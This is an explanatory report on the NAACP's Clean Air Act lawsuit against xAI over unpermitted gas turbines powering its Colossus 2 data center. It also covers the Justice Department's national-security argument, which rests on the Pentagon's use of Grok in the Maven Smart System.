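# National security as a legal argument against environmental enforcement on AI data centers

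## What is the xAI lawsuit, and how is US air pollution law enforced?

In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to dismiss a lawsuit over air pollution from gas turbines. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. The department argued that the lawsuit threatened national security because the US military relies on xAI's AI model, Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had brought the case under the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, which lets private citizens sue to enforce it.

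In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June (the June motion), the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it permanently dismissed. The department accused the NAACP of seeking to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations, and attached a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (the Stanley declaration). Chief Judge Debra Brown of the Northern District of Mississippi let the government join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the case, and on 30 October she denied xAI's separate request for dismissal. The lawsuit continues, and no court has yet held xAI liable for breaking the law.

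### The parties

The plaintiffs are the NAACP, a national organization founded in 1909, and its Mississippi State Conference. The state conference has more than 12,000 members, over 140 of them in DeSoto County, where the turbines stand. The national organization has more than 2,500 members in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes several members who live near the turbines, including a registered nurse who rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. These details matter legally because an organization that sues in federal court on its members' behalf must show that at least one of them has suffered or faces a real injury. Two nonprofit legal groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the plaintiffs.

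The defendants are xAI and its wholly owned subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, and the gas turbines on it (the Southaven plant). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) names the parent company instead. Mississippi's air rules apply because the turbines are in that state, although the electricity goes to Tennessee and people in both states breathe the exhaust.

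The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt from permit requirements, which the NAACP disputes. Governor Tate Reeves later wrote to the court in support of the company, citing its investment of roughly $20 billion in the state, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules and oversees the states, and the Justice Department represents it in court. On 16 June, EPA told reporters that it was not a party to the lawsuit, according to *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026). Three weeks later, the Justice Department said that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the motion. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described this as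 correcting an apparent mistake.

### Why a data center has its own gas plant

The most likely reason is speed. Before a utility can serve a very large new customer, it often has to add power lines, substations and generating capacity, and that can take years. xAI has advertised its own construction as "outpacing every estimate".

The company had done the same at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, announced in June 2024. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI at first ran that site on 35 gas turbines without permits. By the end of summer 2025, Colossus 1 got its power from permitted turbines and from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region.

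xAI bought a property in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025. Two months later, the city's utility said it had discussed options for supplying xAI with up to 1.1 gigawatts from the grid, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, but had no final request to approve or refuse. That summer, xAI met Mississippi officials about building its own 1.2-gigawatt gas plant in Southaven. A plant of that size needs an air permit, which the state did not approve until March 2026.

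The trailer-mounted turbines at the center of the lawsuit supplied power before the state approved the permanent plant. Emails that the NAACP obtained through public records requests show that xAI told the state agency on 25 July 2025 that it would bring in "temporary turbines on site to be used prior to receiving the air permit". The agency agreed four days later, and the first three turbines were on the site by 1 August. Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running, about two months before the permanent plant was approved.

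The temporary plant grew from 18 turbines in October 2025 to at least 27 by early January 2026, when their combined capacity was at least 495 megawatts. By June 2026 there were 57, according to court filings reported by the news outlet Mississippi Today and also covered in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). xAI told an appeals court in October that the turbines were "truly temporary", that a state order set a retirement date for each, and that it had already removed nearly a dozen.

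### How the Clean Air Act works

EPA first sets national standards for outdoor air. To protect public health, these standards cap the concentrations of common pollutants such as ozone, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and fine particulate matter (particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs). They apply to the air across a whole area, so they don't limit emissions from any single smokestack.

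Each state then writes a state implementation plan, a set of rules for meeting and maintaining the standards. EPA must approve the plan and can require changes if it proves inadequate. Once EPA approves it, the state's rules are also enforceable under federal law. The NAACP can therefore accuse xAI in federal court of violating Mississippi regulations, even though Mississippi's own agency sees no violation.

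Since 1977 the act has also required a permit before anyone builds or expands a major stationary source, meaning a large fixed plant. A facility like this one is "major" if it has the potential to emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 580 tons of carbon monoxide. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides for the plant as it stood in October 2026. These are the plaintiffs' numbers, and the NAACP based its early estimates on manufacturers' specifications and on emission rates that xAI's consultant gave the state, because without a permit there was no public monitoring record. Even if the nitrogen oxide estimate were several times too high, the plant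 would still be above the threshold.

To get the permit, a company must show through computer modeling that its plant will not push local air pollution above the national standards. The public can see the application and comment on it. The company must also install what the act calls the best available control technology, which is judged by the largest reduction in each pollutant that the permitting authority finds achievable after weighing energy use, cost and other effects. This requirement could make a large difference at Southaven, where only some of the turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. In its permit application for the permanent plant, MZX Tech gave a nitrogen oxide rate of 2 parts per million for turbines of that type with the catalyst. Its consultant gave 25 parts per million for the larger trailer-mounted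 machines, which lack it.

The permit program depends on whether the local air officially meets national standards. EPA lists DeSoto County as meeting them, so the county falls under "prevention of significant deterioration", a program that aims to keep clean areas clean. Areas that fail the standards come under a separate program. xAI cites EPA's listing as evidence that its turbines do no harm. The NAACP accepts that the listing determines the program, but says that monitors in DeSoto County and Memphis have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years.

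Mississippi's plan also requires construction permits for smaller stationary sources, with fifteen categories of exemption. One category covers mobile sources, meaning vehicles and movable engines, and the permit dispute is largely about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as one.

EPA has separate rules for about 190 "hazardous air pollutants", substances that can damage health even at very low concentrations. A plant counts as a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of them combined. A major source needs approval before construction. EPA's standard for stationary combustion turbines also limits formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and requires emissions tests and continuous monitoring. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde a year.

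### Who enforces the law

EPA has the widest powers. It can order a company to comply, impose an administrative penalty, or sue for civil penalties and a court order. Some violations are also crimes. States must include an enforcement program in their plans and normally handle enforcement against plants inside their borders, but EPA can act where a state has failed to enforce its plan. Federal and state officials both have enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide which violations to pursue.

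The state agency declined to act against xAI over the Southaven turbines after concluding that they needed no permit, and EPA has brought no enforcement case against xAI or MZX Tech (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

Congress gave private citizens the right to enforce the Clean Air Act when it rewrote the law in 1970. Federal and state officials had brought few cases under the earlier air pollution laws, and Congress wanted citizens to be able to act when officials did not. It also hoped the prospect of private lawsuits would push the agencies to do more themselves. But it feared a flood of litigation, so it put conditions on the right to sue. In 1987 the Supreme Court, interpreting a similar part of the Clean Water Act, wrote that citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" government enforcement. The U.S. Department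 of Justice quotes that phrase to argue that citizens must give way when the government objects. Brown held instead that Congress meant to let citizens sue when regulators decline to. Her ruling could matter beyond air pollution because the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main hazardous waste laws contain similar provisions.

### The citizen-suit provision, part by part

Section 304 of the act (42 U.S.C. 7604) opens the courts to any "person", a term that includes organizations. Citizens may sue:

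- anyone who violates an emission standard or limitation, which the act defines broadly enough to include state-plan rules, permit requirements and the rules on hazardous pollutants;
- EPA itself, if it fails to carry out a duty that the law leaves it no choice about;
- anyone who builds a major facility without the permit that the deterioration program requires.

The NAACP's case combines claims about emission standards with a claim about construction without a permit.

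A citizen must give EPA, the state and the alleged violator 60 days' notice before suing over a violation of an emission standard. This gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. The NAACP sent its notice letter on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April, 60 days later. A claim about building without the permit required by the deterioration program needs no notice period.

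The government can use those 60 days to file its own suit. Under the diligent-prosecution bar, a citizen may not sue over a violation of an emission standard if EPA or the state "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting a civil action" in court over the same violation. Telling the company in a letter that it is exempt does not trigger the bar, and neither does deciding to do nothing. No government body has sued xAI, so the bar does not apply to the NAACP.

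Citizens must also send their complaint to EPA and the US attorney general. If the two sides agree on a settlement that needs court approval, the federal government has a right to review it first. The government may also join the lawsuit as a party, or intervene, "as a matter of right at any time in the proceeding". The legal commentary site Balls & Strikes noted that the act gives this right to EPA's administrator, which helps explain why the Justice Department added Zeldin to the motion in July.

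The Justice Department argued that its right to join the suit includes a right to end it, although the text on intervention doesn't mention dismissal. It added that judges may not review its reasons for ending the suit. National security is therefore the government's motive for using the power it claims, not the legal source of that power.

A citizen who wins can get a court order requiring the violator to comply. The NAACP wants the turbines shut off until xAI has the required permits and controls. It has also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would shut them off before trial (Southern Environmental Law Center, *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution*, 2026). Brown first set a hearing on that request for 24 August, but it had not taken place by mid-October.

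The court can also impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. At the maximum rate, one violation that lasted a full year would cost about $45 million, far less than the $20 billion that xAI is investing in Mississippi. An order to switch off the turbines threatens the company much more. The penalties go to the US Treasury, not to the plaintiffs. The Justice Department sees this as a reason to treat the case as the government's own, because the NAACP is seeking money for the United States over the government's objection. This reasoning supports the Article II argument that the Constitution gives the president control of federal law enforcement and so bars private citizens from enforcing the law when the government objects.

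### Chronology

- **13 February 2026:** The NAACP gives notice that it intends to sue.
- **March:** Mississippi regulators approve a permit for permanent turbines at the Southaven site.
- **9 April:** The NAACP (2026) and two other groups appeal against that permit, which covers 41 turbines.
- **14 April:** The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sue xAI and MZX Tech.
- **6 May:** The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction.
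- **15 June:** The Justice Department files the June motion; xAI also seeks dismissal that month.
- **8 July:** Kanu and Wittenberg report that EPA's administrator has joined the June motion.
- **August:** Brown says in a telephone conference that she intends to refuse the government's request, and the government later appeals.
- **12 October:** xAI asks the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to pause the case.
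- **Mid-October:** The Fifth Circuit refuses a pause.
- **19 October:** Brown lets the government join the case but not dismiss it (the 19 October order).
- **23 October:** The Justice Department files a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the government can end the suit.
- **30 October:** Brown refuses xAI's motion to dismiss (the 30 October order), ruling among other things that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).
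- **22 November:** The plaintiffs' case page, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, lists no later ruling, including on the preliminary injunction.

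## Did xAI's gas turbines need air permits?

If Brown had dismissed the case, as the Justice Department requested, there would have been no ruling on whether xAI broke the law. The answer depends mostly on whether a gas turbine on a trailer is a mobile source, as Mississippi's regulators and xAI maintain, or part of a stationary source, as the NAACP argues. Brown rejected the mobile-source interpretation on 30 October.

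### Mississippi's position

The state agency gave two reasons for the exemption in a two-paragraph letter to xAI on 29 July 2025. Each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would be at Southaven for less than twelve months, which made it "temporary". The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) objected that neither xAI nor the agency had cited any law for the second reason. The time limit probably comes from EPA's definition of a nonroad engine, a category that covers portable generators and similar equipment but excludes a portable engine that stays in one place for more than twelve months.

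The state explained its position more fully a year later in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which MZX Tech also signed. The two sides agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements". According to the order, the agency had "exercised its discretion" in allowing the turbines to operate as mobile sources. In return, MZX Tech agreed to bring in no more turbines after 15 July 2026, keep the existing emission controls running, report every two weeks on removals, and retire each turbine by a set date. If the company breaks a condition for a particular turbine, that turbine immediately stops counting as a mobile source and needs a permit.

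This last condition makes the state's reading hard to defend as an interpretation of its plan, because whether a machine is mobile should not depend on whether its owner files reports on time. The arrangement looks more like a conditional decision not to enforce, and such a decision does not stop a citizen from suing. The NAACP cites a 2002 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the western states let a citizen suit go ahead even though the state agency had decided that no permit was necessary. That ruling does not bind courts in Mississippi.

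The order also lets thirteen turbines run past their twelve-month limit, until 31 December 2026, because supply problems have delayed the permanent plant. Three of them arrived on 1 August 2025, so they could stay for 17 months. The agency justified the extension by saying that these turbines are among the cleanest on the site and can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. This has no bearing on whether they are temporary, though it is a sensible reason to prefer them to the other turbines. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026), published by Mississippi Today, reports that the agency declined to explain the extension further. In May, the agency had told the same outlet that xAI did not have to notify it before adding turbines. When the outlet asked whether there was any limit on their number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

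### The NAACP's reply and the federal definitions

The NAACP argues that the turbines work together as one fixed power plant. The smallest model at Southaven, the SMT-130, weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 14 feet tall and almost 100 feet long once installed. The turbines stand on concrete pads, and xAI has run gas, water and electric lines to each of them. By May it had also installed 17 transformers and three structures that probably house electrical switches. Mississippi's plan defines a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits or may emit regulated pollutants. That definition covers the Southaven installation.

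The plan also does not exempt temporary plants. None of its fifteen exemptions depends on how long equipment stays. Another rule lets the state's Permit Board give facilities that will be at a site only temporarily a permit covering several locations. The board would have little use for that power if temporary facilities needed no permit.

The plan does exempt mobile sources, but it does not define them. The NAACP therefore relies on federal definitions, in four steps:

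1. EPA's regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines do not propel themselves or carry anything, so only "nonroad engine" could fit.
2. The Clean Air Act excludes from that category any engine subject to EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources.
3. Those standards apply to stationary gas turbines that can burn fuel at a rate of at least 10 million British thermal units an hour. According to the NAACP, every turbine in its complaint exceeds that.
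4. For these standards, a turbine is "stationary" if it does not propel itself and is not meant to move while working. EPA adds that it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability".

The trailer makes no difference on this reading. The argument is weakest at its first step, because a state could say it knows best what an undefined word in its own plan means. But a state plan must be at least as strict as federal law requires, which limits Mississippi's ability to exempt large plants from permits by reading the word broadly.

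xAI could also dispute the separate claim about building a major source without a permit. Under the federal rules, that violation requires on-site construction "of a permanent nature". The NAACP points to the concrete, pipes and transformers, which would take significant time to remove. It adds that a company could otherwise avoid the permit program forever by replacing one set of temporary turbines with another.

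### What EPA has said about temporary turbines

EPA updated its turbine standards in January 2026. *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (EPA, 2026) states that the agency had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. EPA also created a category called "stationary temporary combustion turbines", so a temporary turbine can still count as stationary. A turbine can stay in that category for up to 24 months, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). If it stays longer, EPA treats it as never having been temporary.

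This rule sets emission standards and did not decide whether the Southaven plant needed a permit. It helps the NAACP because it keeps portable turbines in the stationary category, the category that requires permits. Earthjustice went further in May, saying that EPA had "confirmed" that large turbines like xAI's need construction and air permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) includes images of the turbines running after the rule came out.

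EPA's new turbine rule may also help companies like xAI later. It exempts portable turbines that EPA regulates as nonroad engines. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that nobody can use this exemption until EPA adopts emission standards and a certification process for them. Trinity's reading is awkward for xAI because the firm reported to Mississippi's regulators on the Southaven turbines. The law firm Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) likewise describes the necessary definition as "yet-to-be-promulgated".

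EPA may create a permit exemption for some data center turbines. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that EPA's head of air policy, Aaron Szabo, told state regulators on 31 March that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centers as mobile sources. Developers could then install some temporary turbines without a construction permit or the best available controls, according to Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”*. But if EPA needs a new policy to exempt the turbines, its current rules probably do not exempt them. A future rule would not necessarily excuse turbines that xAI had already been running.

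### How many turbines, and how much pollution

In its complaint of 14 April, the NAACP used satellite photographs and emails from xAI's consultant to count 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In a brief three weeks later, it counted 33, using photographs taken on the day it sued.

Both figures now look too low. The state's July order includes an inventory, based on dates from MZX Tech, that lists 37 turbines on the site on 14 April and 54 on 6 May. The plaintiffs' later figure of about 57 by mid-May, which Particle News reported, is close to the inventory's 58. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, found a similar number in regulators' emails that July. The fleet reached 69 on 15 July. The expected outputs in the inventory total about 1,700 megawatts, more than the 1,200 of the permanent plant that the temporary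 turbines were supposed to precede.

The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates, and no court has tested them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the latest totals. The table compares those totals with the major-source thresholds and the limit in the permanent plant's permit.

| Fleet or limit | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Formaldehyde, tons a year | Where the figure comes from |
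|---|---|---|---|
| 27 turbines | About 1,700 | About 19 | NAACP complaint, April 2026 |
| 33 turbines | 2,508 | 25 | Earthjustice, May 2026 |
| Latest estimate for the plant | More than 5,000 | 47 | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 |
| Major-source threshold | 250 | 10 | Clean Air Act |
| 41 permanent turbines | 423 | Not given | Permit limit, cited in the NAACP complaint |

These numbers describe what the turbines could emit in a year. Actual emissions were probably lower, because the turbines did not all run constantly. Thermal images from 31 October 2025, for example, showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running. But the permit threshold also depends on potential emissions, so idle hours alone don't bring a plant below it.

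The NAACP's estimate for nitrogen oxides is far above the 250-ton threshold. The six turbines it added to its count in May account for about 775 tons of that estimate, or roughly 130 tons each, so two of them together would pass the threshold. One alone would not, so it matters that the NAACP treats the fleet as a single plant. The formaldehyde estimate is closer to its threshold. If the April estimate were twice the true figure, the original 27 turbines would fall just below the 10-ton threshold.

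Of the 69 turbines, only the 14 SMT-130s have the catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides. The other 55 inject purified water, which reduces emissions much less. The NAACP's estimate of emissions from the first 27 turbines is about ten times the limit in the permanent plant's permit, per megawatt of capacity.

The NAACP also says that those 27 turbines made the plant the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11-county Memphis area. It compares the turbines' potential emissions of 1,733 tons with the 743 tons reported for the next-largest source. The comparison overstates the gap because it sets potential emissions against actual ones.

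### Evidence on local air and health

xAI sought no permit for the temporary turbines, so it did not have to model their effect on local air. The closest substitute is the modeling that Trinity did for MZX Tech's application to build the permanent plant. Trinity assumed emissions of almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and found that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. Regulators use these levels to decide when a plant needs closer study. They are lower than the national air standards, so exceeding one does not mean that the air is unhealthy.

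A state official said that the permanent plant would not expose any nearby residents to unhealthy pollution levels, according to Particle News. The NAACP argues that the temporary fleet must be worse because it could emit at least four times as much. That is likely, but differences in stacks and exhaust temperatures also affect where pollution goes. A model of the temporary turbines would have settled the question.

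An expert reviewed published research on the turbines' pollutants for the NAACP's brief. That research links even short-term increases in exposure with more hospital admissions for heart failure, stroke and respiratory disease. Children, older people and those who are already ill face the greatest risk. According to Earthjustice, the nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away. This is good evidence that the emissions could harm people, but it doesn't measure how much the turbines have affected anyone in Southaven. The NAACP can prove that a permit was missing without such a measurement, but one would help persuade a judge to shut the turbines down.

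Local air records alone can't show how much the Southaven turbines pollute. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto County and Shelby County an "F" for ozone in 2026, but it had given them the same grade in 2024, before the turbines arrived. According to the complaint, high-ozone days in DeSoto County have been increasing since 2019. Particle News reported that residents also cite a University of Tennessee study that linked xAI's earlier turbines to more air pollution in Greater Memphis. That study covered turbine use before the Southaven permit dispute, so it cannot show what the present fleet emits.

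The state's July order requires MZX Tech to test emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds, but only from the 14 turbines with catalysts. It exempts the 55 turbines likely to produce most of the pollution. xAI said on 30 July that it was "rapidly removing" the mobile turbines as permanent power became available, and investing in new emission controls for them. It also promised sound walls and silencers.

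### The earlier dispute at Colossus 1

The 35 unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis had already drawn the same complaint. xAI was running 16 of them by August 2024 and had installed the rest by the end of March 2025, for a total of about 421 megawatts. The site is next to Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. Its residents, the NAACP and other groups held public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters and comments asking officials to stop the turbines.

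The dispute ended when Shelby County gave an xAI subsidiary a permit to run a different set of 15 turbines. The permit required catalysts on them and capped their nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year. It did not settle whether the original 35 turbines had been legal. According to the NAACP, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

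The permit also gave the NAACP a useful comparison. The 15 turbines it covers are SMT-130s, the same model as 14 of the turbines at Southaven, so Shelby County regulates the model as a stationary source while Mississippi classifies it as mobile. xAI could answer that the Memphis turbines are permanent and the Southaven ones are temporary, but that difference only helps xAI if the law exempts temporary plants.

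### What the 30 October order decided

Brown held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected xAI's constitutional objections to the suit. Unless she revises her holding on mobile sources or an appeals court overturns it, it removes the exemption that xAI and the state had relied on since July 2025.

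The ruling on the motion to dismiss does not establish that xAI broke the law, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those facts. Some should be easy to prove, because MZX Tech agreed in the July order that it operates the turbines, and nobody claims that the turbines have permits. xAI can still challenge the emissions estimates, which matter most for the two major-source claims. The basic claim under Mississippi's plan doesn't depend on those estimates, because the plan requires permits for smaller stationary sources too. Brown also has not decided what penalty or court order would follow from a violation.

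### Permits and removals since then

The temporary turbines still have no permits. Mississippi's Permit Board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). That permit covers different models and does not apply to the temporary turbines. Under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later does not excuse a company from liability for building or operating without one.

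xAI had removed 11 turbines by 31 August, as Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reported. Those were all the removals that the state's schedule required by then. The next two are due by 17 December and another 14 by the end of the year. The remaining 42 turbines, none of which has a catalyst, may stay until dates between March and July 2027.

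## What did the Pentagon say about Grok, and what does it show?

The government's security case rests mainly on the Stanley declaration, a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief. The declaration is good evidence that the US military uses Grok for important work, but weaker evidence that switching off the Southaven turbines would disrupt that work, because the June motion does not explain how the military's version of Grok depends on them. Whether the turbines need permits is a separate question that has nothing to do with the military.

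### What Stanley told the court

The US Department of Justice quoted Stanley as calling Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". The military's version, the Grok Gov Model, derives from xAI's commercial models. The Pentagon uses it in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for tracking a battlefield and planning strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven combines intelligence from satellites, drones and other sources on one screen. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and officers can plan a response without switching programs. By 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding Maven data from 179 sources.

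According to the declaration, quoted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), Grok supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" within Maven. Stanley did not say how much of Grok's work falls into each category.

Stanley gave two figures, both quoted in The Debrief (2026), to show how few alternatives the military has. He said Grok is one of four proprietary models "capable of supporting national security applications", and xAI is one of only three providers equipped for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He expected the number of such providers to stay small because initial certification takes "enormous resources". Some press reports merged the two figures. For example, The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* described Grok as one of four models for classified networks, which makes it sound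 slightly easier to replace than Stanley claimed.

Stanley also wrote that the Grok Gov Model has features "found in no other frontier AI model", but the June motion does not identify them. He called xAI's ability to run data centers on a massive scale "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production", according to *Musk's Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* from the Russian state outlet RT.

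His warning about the lawsuit concerned possible shortages of energy and "reserve compute capability" (spare computing capacity). If either shortage stopped the Pentagon from deploying, refining or upgrading the Grok Gov Model, he wrote, many tools used by military and civilian staff would suffer severely. Terrill reports a more specific concern that, without the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok.

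### The claim about 2,000 targets

Stanley's most widely reported claim concerns the war with Iran, which began in February 2026 and which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. According to The Debrief, he said that "frontier workflows" in the Maven Smart System "enabled U.S. forces" to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model had made possible.

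The Justice Department made Grok the subject of that sentence. In the June motion, it wrote that Grok had "enabled" the strikes, adding in parentheses that it did so through Maven. It credited Grok again in its complaint of 23 October, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Some reporters went further. The Debrief reported that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles, which Stanley's sentence does not support.

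The change matters because Grok is only one part of Maven. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts spot threats in drone video. It initially ran on Claude, a model from xAI's competitor Anthropic, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War. RT also mentions reports that software incorporating Claude processed outdated data behind a US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. If those reports are right, Grok was not the only commercial model the military used in the war.

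A month before the declaration, Stanley described the same campaign to Congress without mentioning Grok. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credited Maven and a second Pentagon system, the War Data Platform, with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He attributed their success to seven years of development and to engineers who worked alongside military users. He named no commercial AI model, so the statement doesn't contradict the declaration, but it suggests that Grok was one part of a system that had many other reasons to work well.

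Outsiders cannot tell from the declaration how large a part Grok played. Terrill notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok during combat missions. It might have proposed targets, or summarized intelligence reports for the people who chose them. Stanley also gave no comparison with an earlier campaign or another model, so the 2,000 figure does not show how many targets US forces would have struck without Grok.

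The figure also does not measure whether the strikes hit the right targets. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, argued that civilian deaths in the war, as many as 1,700 by May 2026, cast serious doubt on claims that AI makes warfare more precise. This criticism does not defeat the government's argument, because the government needs only to show that the military relies on Grok, but it is a reason not to treat the figure as proof of military benefit.

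### The government's other reasons

The Justice Department also cited presidential policy. On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and called expanding energy infrastructure "an immediate and pressing priority". Three days later, he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The department also cited an EPA initiative whose main aims include supporting AI, and a December 2025 memorandum in which the EPA told enforcement staff to consider executive orders. These documents show that the administration wants more AI and more energy, but they contain no evidence about how the military would fare without the Southaven turbines.

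In a national security memorandum dealing directly with the military, issued on 5 June 2026, ten days before the June motion, Trump blamed earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". This concern supports keeping xAI available as one of several suppliers, but it fits less well with the suggestion that the military could not manage without xAI.

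Governor Tate Reeves's letter of 29 May mostly concerns Mississippi's economy. Reeves urged the federal government "to take immediate action to intervene", according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). He wrote that xAI's investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, DeSoto County News reported. He argued that a shutdown would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy and upset the balance between state and federal power under the Clean Air Act. Reeves is well placed to speak about jobs and state regulators, but he has no special knowledge of what the Pentagon needs from Grok.

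xAI made its own statement on 12 October, when it asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case. The company told the appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". It did not name the conflict, as Bot Mutiny pointed out, and for support it cited declarations already filed in the lower court. The statement therefore may add no new evidence to what Stanley had sworn in June. By then, the United States and Iran had also moved toward ending their war: The Debrief reported on 18 June that an initial deal was coming together.

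The government's language became stronger over the same period. In June, the Justice Department described AI innovation that "supports" the Pentagon's operations. By 23 October, it was describing "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" them. The complaint cited the same declaration.

The department maintains that its reasons do not determine whether the judge must dismiss the case. In Insurance Journal's *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk's xAI Data Centers in Court* (2026), its spokesperson Matthew Nies defended them as part of ordinary enforcement, which "requires balancing public interests, including national security". The plaintiffs called the security concerns "vague" in NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab*. That is a reasonable description of the connection to the turbines, but it is unfair to Stanley's account of how the military uses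 Grok, which is fairly specific.

### How much does the military depend on Grok?

The lawsuit would threaten military operations only if the military needed Grok, its version of Grok needed Colossus 2, and Colossus 2 needed the temporary turbines. There would also have to be no adequate substitute for the power, the computing or the model.

There is little reason to doubt that the military uses Grok. Stanley swore to it, and his office oversees the systems involved. xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

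The Pentagon's need for Grok is harder to establish, because the Pentagon has deliberately bought from several companies. It announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day as xAI's, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI website, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join it, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. Maven has worked with both Claude and Grok, so its design does not tie it to one company's model.

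Stanley himself counts two other providers that can already do critical work on secret and top-secret networks. His point about the cost of certification explains why the Pentagon could not quickly bring in a new supplier, but not why the two certified ones could not take over some of Grok's work.

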